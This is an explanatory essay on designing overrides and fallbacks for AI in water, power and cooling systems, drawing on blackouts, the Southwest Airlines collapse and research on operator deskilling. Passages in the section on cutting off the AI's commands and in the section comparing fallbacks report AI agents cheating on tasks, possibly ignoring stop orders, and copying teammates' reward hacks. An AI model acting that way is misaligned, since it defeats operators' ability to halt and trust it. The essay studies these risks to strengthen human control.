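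ENTSO-E (2026) found that the blackout had many interacting causes, including oscillations and uneven voltage control, so manual switches don't explain all of it. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that didn't respond to voltage, and some conventional ones gave less support than the rules required. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. The panel's remedies rely on technology that grid companies can already install, so the blackout isn't an argument for using AI in voltage control.

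### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines lost control of its schedule even though an airline has days, rather than seconds, to respond. A winter storm on 21 December 2022 led it to cancel nearly all its flights in Denver and then at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews are based. Crews generally work in three-day sequences, so a crew that misses its first flight leaves later ones uncovered. Southwest's chief operating officer told the US Senate that by 24 December the weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

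Southwest's scheduling software, an optimisation tool, never stopped running. But schedulers couldn't enter changes as fast as flights were being cancelled, and without up-to-date assignments the software couldn't find crews for the uncovered flights. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that staff ended up matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. The airline had the pilots but couldn't get them to the right planes. On each day of the disruption, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots were travelling as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty planes, many of them on routes it had cancelled.

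To cover this case, the test needs a second condition, that the fallback can keep up with the work. In a made-up example, schedulers can repair 100 crew assignments an hour while cancellations break 150. After 12 hours they are 600 behind and the backlog is still growing, so the takeover never finishes. If the airline then cuts enough flights that only 50 assignments break each hour, the same schedulers can clear the backlog in another 12 hours.

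Southwest did something similar on 26 December, when it decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December. Its fallback in practice was to run far fewer flights, and if it had planned for that, it might have cut the schedule sooner. In all, it cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights and disrupted over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023).

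The witnesses disagreed about the cause. Watterson blamed poor preparation for winter, such as too little de-icing equipment. Murray blamed years of neglect of the crew-scheduling technology and related processes, and noted that a similar breakdown in October 2021 had cost $75 million. Both had an interest in which explanation was accepted. Murray also testified that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble, which suggests that the software was not the main problem.

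No AI made a bad decision here, and a better optimiser would probably have helped. Southwest has since spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including on programs that reassign aircraft and crews after a disruption. It rose from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025). Neither ranking measures whether its schedulers could cope if the new programs failed. The case is most useful as a warning about capacity, because manual scheduling had worked well enough in ordinary disruptions and so gave managers little idea of how it would perform in an extreme one.

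### Buying time, and what it costs

Storage and reserves, such as water in a tank, stock in a warehouse, idle generators or crews on standby, lengthen the time to harm. All of them cost money every day, and some have side effects. Water, for example, loses its disinfectant when it sits too long in a full tank. Market pressure also reduces reserves. At the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Senator Maria Cantwell suggested that the airlines with more staff than they needed had coped best with a storm. Paul Hudson, a passenger advocate, told her that the government sets no minimum for such reserves.

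Limits on the size and rate of each action give people time to spot a mistake. Suppose the water optimiser may draw down a full tank by no more than 500 cubic metres an hour. Reaching the minimum of 6,000 cubic metres then takes at least 12 hours, so operators on more than one shift can question the decision. In Iberia, some generators had no limit on how fast they could change their output, and ENTSO-E found that their changes were sometimes as abrupt as switching equipment on or off.

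Limits on an AI system's actions slow its response to cheap electricity or a sudden change in demand. In an emergency, they can do harm, since FirstEnergy needed to disconnect 1,500 megawatts quickly. It therefore makes sense to put tight limits on actions that save money and looser ones on actions that protect the grid.

Dividing a system into regions that can run alone stops a failure from spreading between them. ENTSO-E (2021) reported that the continental European grid split in two for an hour in January 2021 with no major effect on customers. That July, Iberia was cut off from the rest of the grid for about an hour and only some customers lost power, according to the EU energy regulators' *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (ACER, 2022). In 2025 the separation protected the rest of Europe but did not protect Iberia, because the fault was inside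 it.

A region also needs enough supply of its own. In 2003 most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated from the grid together and kept running. The larger area that had first separated from the rest of the grid had been importing electricity, and much of it lost power. Preparing regions to stand alone means paying for generators, pumps or stock that they could otherwise share. Where the regions don't already exist, this is probably the most expensive of these choices.

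An organisation can also let the system recommend actions but require a person to approve them. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), includes human approval in "bounded deployment", along with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and a way to reverse changes. Approval takes staff time and delays every action, so it suits dispatch and slower decisions. It protects less than it appears to if people have no source of information besides the system. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, were helpless without their alarms, even though the alarms only gave advice.

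Neighbouring organisations can buy from different suppliers to reduce the risk that their systems fail together. Thapa and colleagues trace such failures to shared data and update channels as well as shared models. On a smaller scale, FirstEnergy's backup server failed in the same way as its main one because it ran the same stalled program. But different systems can conflict. Southwest replanned its aircraft with one program and its crews with another, and Murray testified that the two could produce contradictory plans. Neighbours with different suppliers therefore need common data formats and a rehearsed way to settle conflicts. They also lose bulk discounts and find it harder to lend each other trained staff.

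The utility can choose among these measures by comparing their annual cost per hour of margin. Raising the water tank's minimum level from a quarter to half full adds an hour and a half for £22,000 a year, or nearly £15,000 per hour. If a remote manual switch costs £5,000 a year and saves the operator an hour's drive, the utility should buy the switch first. This comparison holds only for failures that leave the switch working. A cyberattack or a telephone outage could disable it along with the optimiser, but the extra water would still be in the tank.

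## Designing the override and the fallback

Extra water in the tank gives the utility time to take back control, and the design of the takeover determines whether that time is enough. First, something triggers the takeover and someone orders it. The equipment then stops taking commands from the AI and goes to a safe state. The fallback starts, people find out what is happening, and eventually someone decides whether to return control to the AI.

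Few organisations have published how their systems handle these steps. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has done so for a machine-learning system that controls cooling equipment, so that system is a useful example to follow through each step.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended settings for the cooling in Google's data centres, and operators checked and applied them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found this too much work and asked for the same savings without the effort. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the settings it chose to the data centre, where a local control system checked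 them before applying them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for an AI that controlled cooling. Some made it less likely that people would need to take back control. The AI discarded actions it had low confidence in, and its choices had to satisfy one set of limits in the cloud and another on site. Other safeguards made it easier to take back control when needed. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time. The designers also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, it was saving about 30% of the energy used for cooling after nine months, up from 12% at launch.

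DeepMind later tested a related system with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university campus and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with conventional rules, and describes how control passed between the AI and the rules.

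Both accounts are now old, and there is little public evidence of what followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also questions whether Google's data-centre controller is confirmed to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn a reward. This matters little here, because the same exits would work with any controller. More importantly, Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often the backup took over from the AI, so the design is better documented than its performance in a real failure.

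### What triggers a takeover, and who orders it

In the Trane buildings, the AI switched off automatically if it broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or failed to propose any action. It could fail to propose an action because of a bug, or because its limits (59 on its actions and 24 on their results) sometimes contradicted each other and left it with no permitted action.

DeepMind or Trane could also switch the AI off by hand if either was uncomfortable with its recommendations. Discomfort is a low standard of evidence, but it was reasonable here because switching the AI off did little harm. The buildings went back to the rules that had controlled them before and used 10% to 15% more energy than under the AI.

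Triggers like these can miss an AI that goes silent or does a poor job within its limits. Silence is easy to detect if the local controller expects a message every five minutes and raises an alarm after missing two. To catch poor performance, which is harder to spot, the water utility could replay each week's demand under the fallback's rules, as it did to estimate the extra running cost, and investigate whenever the AI scheduler's bill was higher.

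An alarm is of little use if nobody on duty has the authority to act on it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that operating rules on power grids name a lead operator in advance, for instance by area. It also describes a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes. The town's half-full tank lasts three hours and a takeover takes an hour and a half, so the last time to decide is an hour and a half after the pumps stop. If the utility's rules require permission from a director who takes two hours to reach on a Sunday, the tank will run dry. The duty operator should be able to order the takeover alone, and should know that managers won't punish a false alarm.

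Requiring a person to approve every action may be less safe than it seems, because approval easily becomes a habit. If a program makes a proposal every five minutes, an operator who spends ten seconds on each will check 288 a day, which takes 48 minutes. After 5,000 good proposals in a row, the operator is unlikely to think hard about the next one. Operators may also push to have this work taken away, as Google's did.

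The utility could ask for approval only when a proposal differs a lot from what the conventional rules would do. It could also test the operators by mixing in a few bad proposals, blocked from reaching the pumps, and counting how many the operators reject.

### Cutting off the AI's commands

The Trane buildings had a switch at the receiving end. Each building's control system accepted the AI's recommendations only while an operator had the switch on, so turning it off made them ineffective even if the AI kept sending them.

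A switch would be weaker if it relied on the AI to obey a stop command, because an AI that breaks rules to finish a task might also ignore an order to stop. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

One switch may not stop everything an AI system has set in motion. If the water scheduler has already loaded tomorrow's timetable into the pump controllers, they will still follow it after the utility disconnects the scheduler. The scheduler's demand forecast may also feed the program that buys electricity. CISA advises operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and of anything that relies on them. Without one, staff may wrongly think they have taken back full control.

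Partial control leads to confusion. Suppose an operator starts pump 3 by hand, believing the scheduler is off. The scheduler still controls pumps 1 and 2, and slows them down because the tank is filling faster than planned. The water level hardly changes, so the operator concludes pump 3 is broken.

Pilots have had similar trouble with conventional automation. Slides from SA Technologies, a consultancy, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have told the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At the waterworks, each pump should have a single selector that gives control either to the scheduler or to the operator, and every screen should show its position. CISA also recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so staff can tell them apart from a colleague's.

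Designers also need to decide what the equipment does between losing the AI and getting commands from the fallback. Switching off is rarely safe for an essential service, since servers overheat without cooling and a tank drains without pumps. Holding the last command usually works for a while, but a pump held at high speed will eventually make the tank overflow. A reasonable default for the water pumps might be to hold their speed for ten minutes and then switch to control by the float switches.

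### Starting the fallback without a jolt

A fallback can do damage by starting abruptly. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which switches controllers without suddenly changing the command to the equipment.

The problem comes from the way conventional controllers work. Suppose that the water utility's fallback adjusts pump speed with a standard type of controller, here slightly simplified:

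*u* = *K* × *e* + *I*

*u* is the pump speed as a percentage of the maximum, and *e* is how far the water level is below its target, in metres. *K* determines how strongly the controller reacts to the current gap. *I* is a running total that grows while the gap lasts, so a small but persistent gap eventually gets a response.

Suppose *K* is 20 and *I* grows by 10 an hour for each metre of gap. The AI has been running the pump at 45% and, to save energy, has kept the water a metre below the fallback's target for ten hours. Meanwhile the fallback, on standby, has been adding up a gap it couldn't close, and its *I* has reached 100. When the operator switches over, the fallback calls for 20 + 100 = 120%, so the pump jumps from 45% to full speed, and the pressure surge could burst an old pipe.

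The fix is to make the standby controller track the real pump speed. While the AI is in charge, the controller keeps resetting *I* so that its output would match that speed. Here *I* would be 45 − 20 = 25. When the controller takes over, its first command is then 45%, and it raises the speed by 10 percentage points an hour while the water stays a metre too low.

The technique is old and inexpensive. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes industrial controllers that make this calculation automatically when an operator switches between manual and automatic control. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller* shows the same method for switching between two automatic controllers. The method should work just as well when one of the controllers is an AI, since the standby controller needs only the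 active controller's command, not the reasoning behind it.

The term has more than one meaning, though, and the difference could matter in an emergency. An engineer quoted on ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, says nearly everyone in his plants expects a controller returning to automatic to take the current reading as its new target. At the waterworks, such a controller would hold the tank at the low level the AI had left it at. The handover would be smooth, but the town would still lack its reserve until someone raised the target.

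A smooth start is also wrong when the AI's last command was dangerous, because the fallback begins by copying that command. The utility therefore needs two ways to take control from the AI, a smooth one for ordinary use and an emergency one that goes straight to the safe state, even though the change is abrupt.

Even after a smooth handover, the fallback starts from the conditions the AI left, such as a low tank or warm pipes. When Luo and colleagues compared the AI with the rules, they excluded the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results.

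### Finding out what is going on

Human operators have no equivalent of tracking unless somebody designs one. An operator who takes over needs situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Losing it is different from long-term skill decay, because even a well-practised operator can lose track of the plant during a single quiet shift.

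In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task. They automated the task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They gave people different degrees of control over it, then made it fail. People with poor situational awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from working on the task to watching it.

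The experiment involved one task and a type of software that few people would now call AI, so a water utility can't use it to decide how many minutes to allow. But the explanation is more about people than software, and people would spend even more time passively watching a more reliable AI.

It also suggests leaving people part of the job as a remedy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied such arrangements, between fully manual and fully automatic control, in another simulated task. At the waterworks, the operator might set the tank's target level each evening and let the scheduler choose the pumps. This takes a few minutes a day and may reduce efficiency, because the operator's target won't always be the cheapest.

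Handovers also tend to happen when the system is hardest to run. The cooling AI gave up control when it could find no permitted action, which is probably more likely when equipment is near its limits or sensors are giving strange readings. An operator who has done nothing for weeks then has to run the plant in difficult conditions. The utility can reduce this problem by triggering the handover earlier, while there is still some slack. It can also let conventional automation take over first, so that people have time to catch up, or reduce demand on the system, as Southwest eventually did by cutting its schedule.

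The operator also needs the right information straight away. For a grid, Mussi and colleagues list the current measurements, which breakers are open, which actions are available and how long operators must wait before switching the same equipment again. Operators also need forecasts and maintenance plans. A water utility could put the equivalent on one screen, along with what the scheduler was about to do. The takeover time should include the time needed to read that screen.

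Some information the fallback needs may exist only inside the AI, such as how to correct for a faulty sensor. In one Trane building, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. The AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F when it wanted water at 45°F. Nobody had to fix the sensor while the AI was running, but fallback rules that set the chiller to 45°F would produce water at 43°F and waste energy. If the sensor had read too low, the water would come out too warm. Engineers can look for such faults by checking where the AI's settings regularly differ from the results it gets.

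### Letting the AI back in

In the Trane buildings, the AI was easier to switch off than to switch on again. DeepMind, Trane or software could switch off AI control, but only a person at Trane could restore it, by turning the same switch back on by hand. If AI control could resume automatically, it might switch on and off repeatedly, with a handover each time.

Before restoring AI control, somebody should know why it ended and what has changed since. The AI should then make proposals for a while without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare them with what the fallback does. Luo and colleagues made such comparisons regularly and found faults in the limits they had set on the AI, some of which had stopped it from doing things that the rules did routinely.

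They also tested each new model on a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood, such as how energy use changes when one of two chillers switches off. Early versions predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without accounting for the AI's own actions, and the usual measures of accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Retesting matters because a model can change while it is out of use. The cooling AI's model was retrained every day, so the version put back into service might differ from the one taken out.

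An AI system is harder to bring back after a long time out of use. The cooling AI learned best from days when it had been in control, because the rules repeated the same settings and so produced little data about others. Sensors also drift and equipment gets dirty while the AI is off. If the water utility's scheduler learns in the same way, it will be out of date after 90 days on the fallback and may need weeks of cautious use before it saves money again. The utility should count those weeks in *D*, the number of days without the system.

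### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies asks operators of critical infrastructure to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. It says operators should set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. Suppliers should specify when AI features can be turned on or off and let the operator control this. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

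The guidance also advises limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and says large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. It is voluntary and leaves operators to choose their own thresholds.

The cooling system had a way to revert, automatic thresholds and an operator-controlled switch years before the guidance came out, so the guidance's requests are practical, at least for a building. But the guidance treats traditional automation and manual operation as alternatives, and manual operation can't replace automation for functions as fast as balancing a grid's frequency.

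### Choosing between the fallbacks

Conventional automation is usually the best fallback for the first minutes or hours. It starts immediately, needs no practice, and does much the same thing every time, so engineers can test it in advance. In the Trane buildings it also kept people comfortable, and the extra energy it used was known.

The weakness of a rule-based fallback is that somebody had to foresee the conditions it would meet. Luo and colleagues note that it is hard to write rules that are close to optimal in all weather and at every level of demand, and that equipment changes over time. Rules that nobody uses also go out of date. If the utility adds a fourth pump and only the scheduler is updated, the fallback will run the waterworks as if it still had three.

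DeepMind's experiments happened to avoid this problem. For three months, DeepMind alternated daily between the AI and the rules to compare them fairly, which tested the fallback every other day. Few organisations would give up half their savings to test a fallback that often. The water utility in the earlier example could test its fallback for one day each quarter at a cost of £16,000 a year, since each day on the fallback costs £4,000.

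Engineers can also write some of the lessons from the AI into the fallback rules, which reduces *R*, the extra running cost. The cooling AI saved energy by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, whereas the rules used a fixed setting. Google's operators learned from the earlier recommendations to spread the load over more equipment.

Manual operation is most useful when nobody foresaw the situation. People can feel that a pipe is hot and realize its sensor must be wrong, phone the hospital, or decide which district should lose pressure first. They can also keep working when the network is down or a court has ruled the software unlawful.

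Staff can't match the AI's pace, however. The cooling AI could change 12 settings every five minutes, or 144 an hour. A person would have to run the plant with fewer changes and wider margins. A manual plan should therefore describe a simpler service and assign enough people to provide it.

A second AI could keep up with the first, and it may well do better than people who haven't run the service for years. It doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, it can monitor the plant continuously while on standby, and it is available at any hour. If the service is too complicated for simple rules, the realistic alternative to a second AI may be a tired operator working from an old manual.

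The objection is that both AIs may fail together, as FirstEnergy's main and backup servers did. The two AIs might share a supplier or read the same broken sensor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unpractised operators would manage a takeover 60% of the time and practised ones 90%. The second AI would manage it 95% of the time if it doesn't share the first one's fault, and never if it does. It is then more reliable than unpractised operators if the chance of a shared fault is below about 37%, but more reliable than practised ones only if that chance is below about 5%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how independent the two systems are and how well the organisation has trained its people.

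Using different suppliers may not be enough if one AI can see the other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on tasks with automatic checks. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These agents weren't running pumps, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiments are a good reason to have a standby AI read the pump's speed directly from the pump, without access to the first AI's messages or past decisions.

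A second AI also doesn't help when the reason for taking control back applies to AI in general, such as a court ruling against automated decisions. The utility could still use one after a simpler fallback has taken over. Float switches or simple controllers would keep the water flowing for the first few hours while the second AI proposed a pumping plan, which an operator could check against the tank level and the pressure gauges. If the plan made no sense, the operator could keep using the simpler fallback.

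## Keeping enough people able to do the work

The comparison between a second AI and human operators was based on the assumption that people would take over successfully 90% of the time if they had practised and 60% if they hadn't. Real figures are scarce because few organisations test their staff on work that software now does. Researchers have measured the loss of skill in a few occupations, and one company discovered it by switching off its software.

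Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, argues that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, an "arbitrary collection of tasks" in her words, as quoted in Inner Airmanship's *isnt it ironic dont you think* (2018). Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) highlights her point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

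At the waterworks, for example, the scheduler handles ordinary nights and leaves burst mains and faulty sensors to the operator. But operators used to learn from the ordinary nights how fast the tank drains and which pump works poorly in hot weather. Bainbridge's argument explains why skill might fade, but not how quickly or which skills fade first.

### Evidence from pilots and doctors

Airline pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of a flight, while mostly conventional software does the rest. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes work by Casner and Schooler in which 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, although they had once mastered the tasks. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up much better than their ability to do the thinking tasks that automation had taken over.

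Hand-flying skills may also have weakened somewhat, since Park and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann whose title says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". If the pattern carries over to a waterworks, an operator who has watched a scheduler for years will still be able to start a pump, but may be slow to work out which one to start.

The best evidence on whether machine learning tools erode people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI advises the doctor by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a tool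 in late 2021. Some examinations were still unaided after that because the centres used the AI only on some days.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a relative fall of about 21%.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, though its size is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The fall did remain after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients' age and sex.

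The researchers didn't adjust for workload. They counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, and doctors who do 74% more examinations may hurry. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

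A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

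This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The experienced doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss may be temporary, and closer to a lapse in attention than a loss of ability. A temporary loss would matter less in a service that can tolerate a poor first week without its AI, but it would still be dangerous where mistakes on the first day do serious damage.

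Other research doesn't settle whether clinicians lose skill when they use AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion* reported that only one study, the Polish one, had direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

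A loss of skill after a few months of using AI is therefore plausible but not established. In most of these studies, people still did the task by hand some of the time, so the results may not apply to an organisation that has fully automated a task for years.

### The Finnish accountants

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company in that position. It had almost 1,000 employees and did accounting for other firms. In 2015 it withdrew a program, apparently conventional rule-based software, that managed fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. The 2018 paper says the company had used the program for more than a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of what is evidently the same company, says that use began in 2008, which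 makes it seven years.

The program handled depreciation, the loss in value that a company records on its assets. This is complicated in Finland because the amount in the accounts can differ from the amount on the tax return. If a firm writes €10,000 off a machine in its accounts but claims only €6,000 of that for tax, it has to keep track of the other €4,000, sometimes for years. Small errors that build up across many assets become very hard to trace. The program calculated both amounts, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask.

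When the program was gone, the accountants had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets, and several found they didn't know how. Some had forgotten, and others had never learned, including one who had started work at about the time the program arrived.

Nobody knew everything the program had been doing, and this gap was the most damaging. Before the switch, the accountants told the company what they wanted from the new system. This achieved little, partly because nobody considered their requests and partly because they didn't know what to ask for. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them explained. The company left out an item that someone had described as a luxury feature, which turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets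 didn't match, and by then nobody had made the allocations for at least a year.

Nobody had noticed the loss of skill earlier because the program worked so well. It made no visible errors, auditors and tax officials had no complaints, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants could read explanations of its calculations but rarely did. One of them recalled not paying attention during training sessions on new tax rules because the program handled them. The accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date disliked the company's decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

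The accountants regained their skills in several ways. They could still open old client records in the withdrawn program, so they worked out its logic by comparing its results with their own. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet, studied the regulations, solved example cases together and wrote manuals. The company made outside courses compulsory and paid the program's supplier for help with the hardest cases. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets alongside other work, now spent most of her time on them.

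Rehiring, retraining and rebuilding records made up a large *B* in the takeback cost that no one had estimated. It could easily have been larger if the old records had no longer opened or a former supplier had been unwilling to help.

The case is limited as evidence because it concerns one company, the researchers never tested anyone's skill, and only four of the people they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. But it directly shows how people cope when software they have relied on for years goes away for good, which the medical studies can't show.

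### Why the loss feeds on itself

In the 2023 study, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the accountants' experience as a set of feedback loops. People can make a tedious task less of a burden by practising until it becomes easy, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which works immediately. Someone who hands it over has less reason to pay attention, so their skill fades. Doing the task by hand would then be even harder, which gives them more reason to leave it to the software.

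Managers' decisions create a second loop. The software saves time and prevents errors, so managers see no need to insist on training, and skills fade across the whole organisation. At the Finnish company, most accountants could choose whether to attend outside courses, and nobody checked what they knew. The loss of skills also strengthened the supplier's bargaining position, as with the water scheduler.

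Explanations may not break these loops. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that the program's explanations had partly encouraged people to rely on it, because they knew they could look things up if they needed to. An AI system that explains its recommendations could have the same effect, so a utility should check how often operators read the explanations.

Some habits are easier to observe than skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest checking whether people track what the system is doing, examine its results and keep their own knowledge current. At the waterworks, a manager could ask the duty operator why the scheduler started pump 2 last night, what changed in the latest electricity contract, and when somebody last rejected a schedule. If the operator couldn't answer, that would be a warning, even if the water supply had never failed.

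### How much practice is enough?

Park and colleagues tried to turn the evidence into a general rule. Their model, from March 2026, tracks a person's skill *H*, from 0 to 1, and the share of work that the person delegates, *D*:

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

The left-hand side is how fast skill changes. The first term on the right is learning, which depends on how quickly people learn (*a*) and the share of work they still do (1 − *D*). People learn faster when they have existing skill to build on, and slower near full skill, when little is left to learn. The small constant *e* lets someone with no skill start learning. The last term is forgetting, at a rate set by *b*.

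If people delegate everything, *D* is 1 and learning stops. With *b* at 0.02 a week, skill after 12 weeks is exp(−0.02 × 12), or 79% of its starting level. This 21% drop matches the Polish result only because Park and colleagues chose *b* to match it.

If people still do some of the work, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Ignoring *e*, it settles at

1 − (*b*/*a*) × *D*/(1 − *D*),

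or at zero if that is negative. How much practice people need therefore depends on how fast they forget compared with how fast they learn. Park and colleagues use very different values of this ratio in different parts of the paper:

| Source of the values | *b*/*a* | Skill with 20% practice | Practice needed to keep 90% of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 0.02 | 92% | 17% |
| School mathematics tests | 0.31 | Near zero | About 75% |
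| Default for the simulations | 0.6 | Near zero | 86% |

The paper's main practical advice is that people should do 20% of tasks without AI. That share could be ample or almost useless under the paper's own formula. The result is different again in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill loss, where someone who practises 20% of the time keeps 11% of full skill at the model's default setting.

The result that Park and colleagues give in support of the 20% rule is also easy to misread. They report that it preserves 92% more capability, which sounds like keeping nearly everything. In fact, skill in their simulation settled at 0.305 with the rule and 0.159 without it. That is 92% more, but still less than a third of full skill. They treat 0.5 as the threshold for resilience, and of the rules they tried, only 40% practice reached it. (The simulated AI could do only about 70% of tasks, which is presumably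 why skill didn't fall to near zero, as the formula would suggest.)

The data behind these values are weak. For each of four fields (colonoscopy, aviation, navigation and education), Park and colleagues fitted one forgetting rate to one number. Such a fit is always possible, so it doesn't test anything, as they partly acknowledge. They also treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, but a small loss could have caused the same failure rate if 38% of the pilots had only just been good enough to pass.

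The colonoscopy fit also leaves out the colonoscopies that the doctors still did unaided, which were 47% of the total. With *D* at 0.53, the formula and the colonoscopy values predict that skill would settle at about 98%, so they can't explain a fall of 21%. And the value of *a* in this fit was assumed, not measured.

The school tests provide more data, with 102 scores from 15 countries. Park and colleagues link falling scores to the spread of internet use but accept that they can't show cause, since curricula changed and the pandemic closed schools. Even if the link is real, it is weak evidence about adults who already know a job. The learning rate is also uncertain. If the forgetting rate is unchanged, the practice needed to keep 90% of skill varies from about 51% to 83% across the learning rate's confidence interval.

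Park and colleagues also claim to have found a threshold. In their simulations, average skill stayed above 0.8 while the AI was less than 80% as capable as a human expert, but fell to 0.16 at 90%. The steepest drop came at about 85%, though this point moved between roughly 82% and 92% when they changed their assumptions. They call the threshold a hypothesis.

The threshold would be of little use to a utility even if it were real, because leading AI models had reached it by about 2023 on the paper's own measure, which uses exam and coding scores. A more useful implication of the paper's model is that once an AI is better than any person, people always end up delegating everything to it unless a rule makes them practise. An organisation that expects its AI to keep improving therefore can't rely on staff to stay in practice by choice.

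The claim that skill is almost impossible to recover has weaker support. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. But by their own equation and default values, a person who starts with no skill and does everything by hand gets halfway to full skill in about 92 time steps, not the 2,000 they report. Falling from full skill to a tenth of it takes about 77 steps, so recovery is about as fast as the loss. The Finnish accountants' progress within two years also suggests that people can relearn, at least with good records and teachers.

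### Choosing which skills to keep

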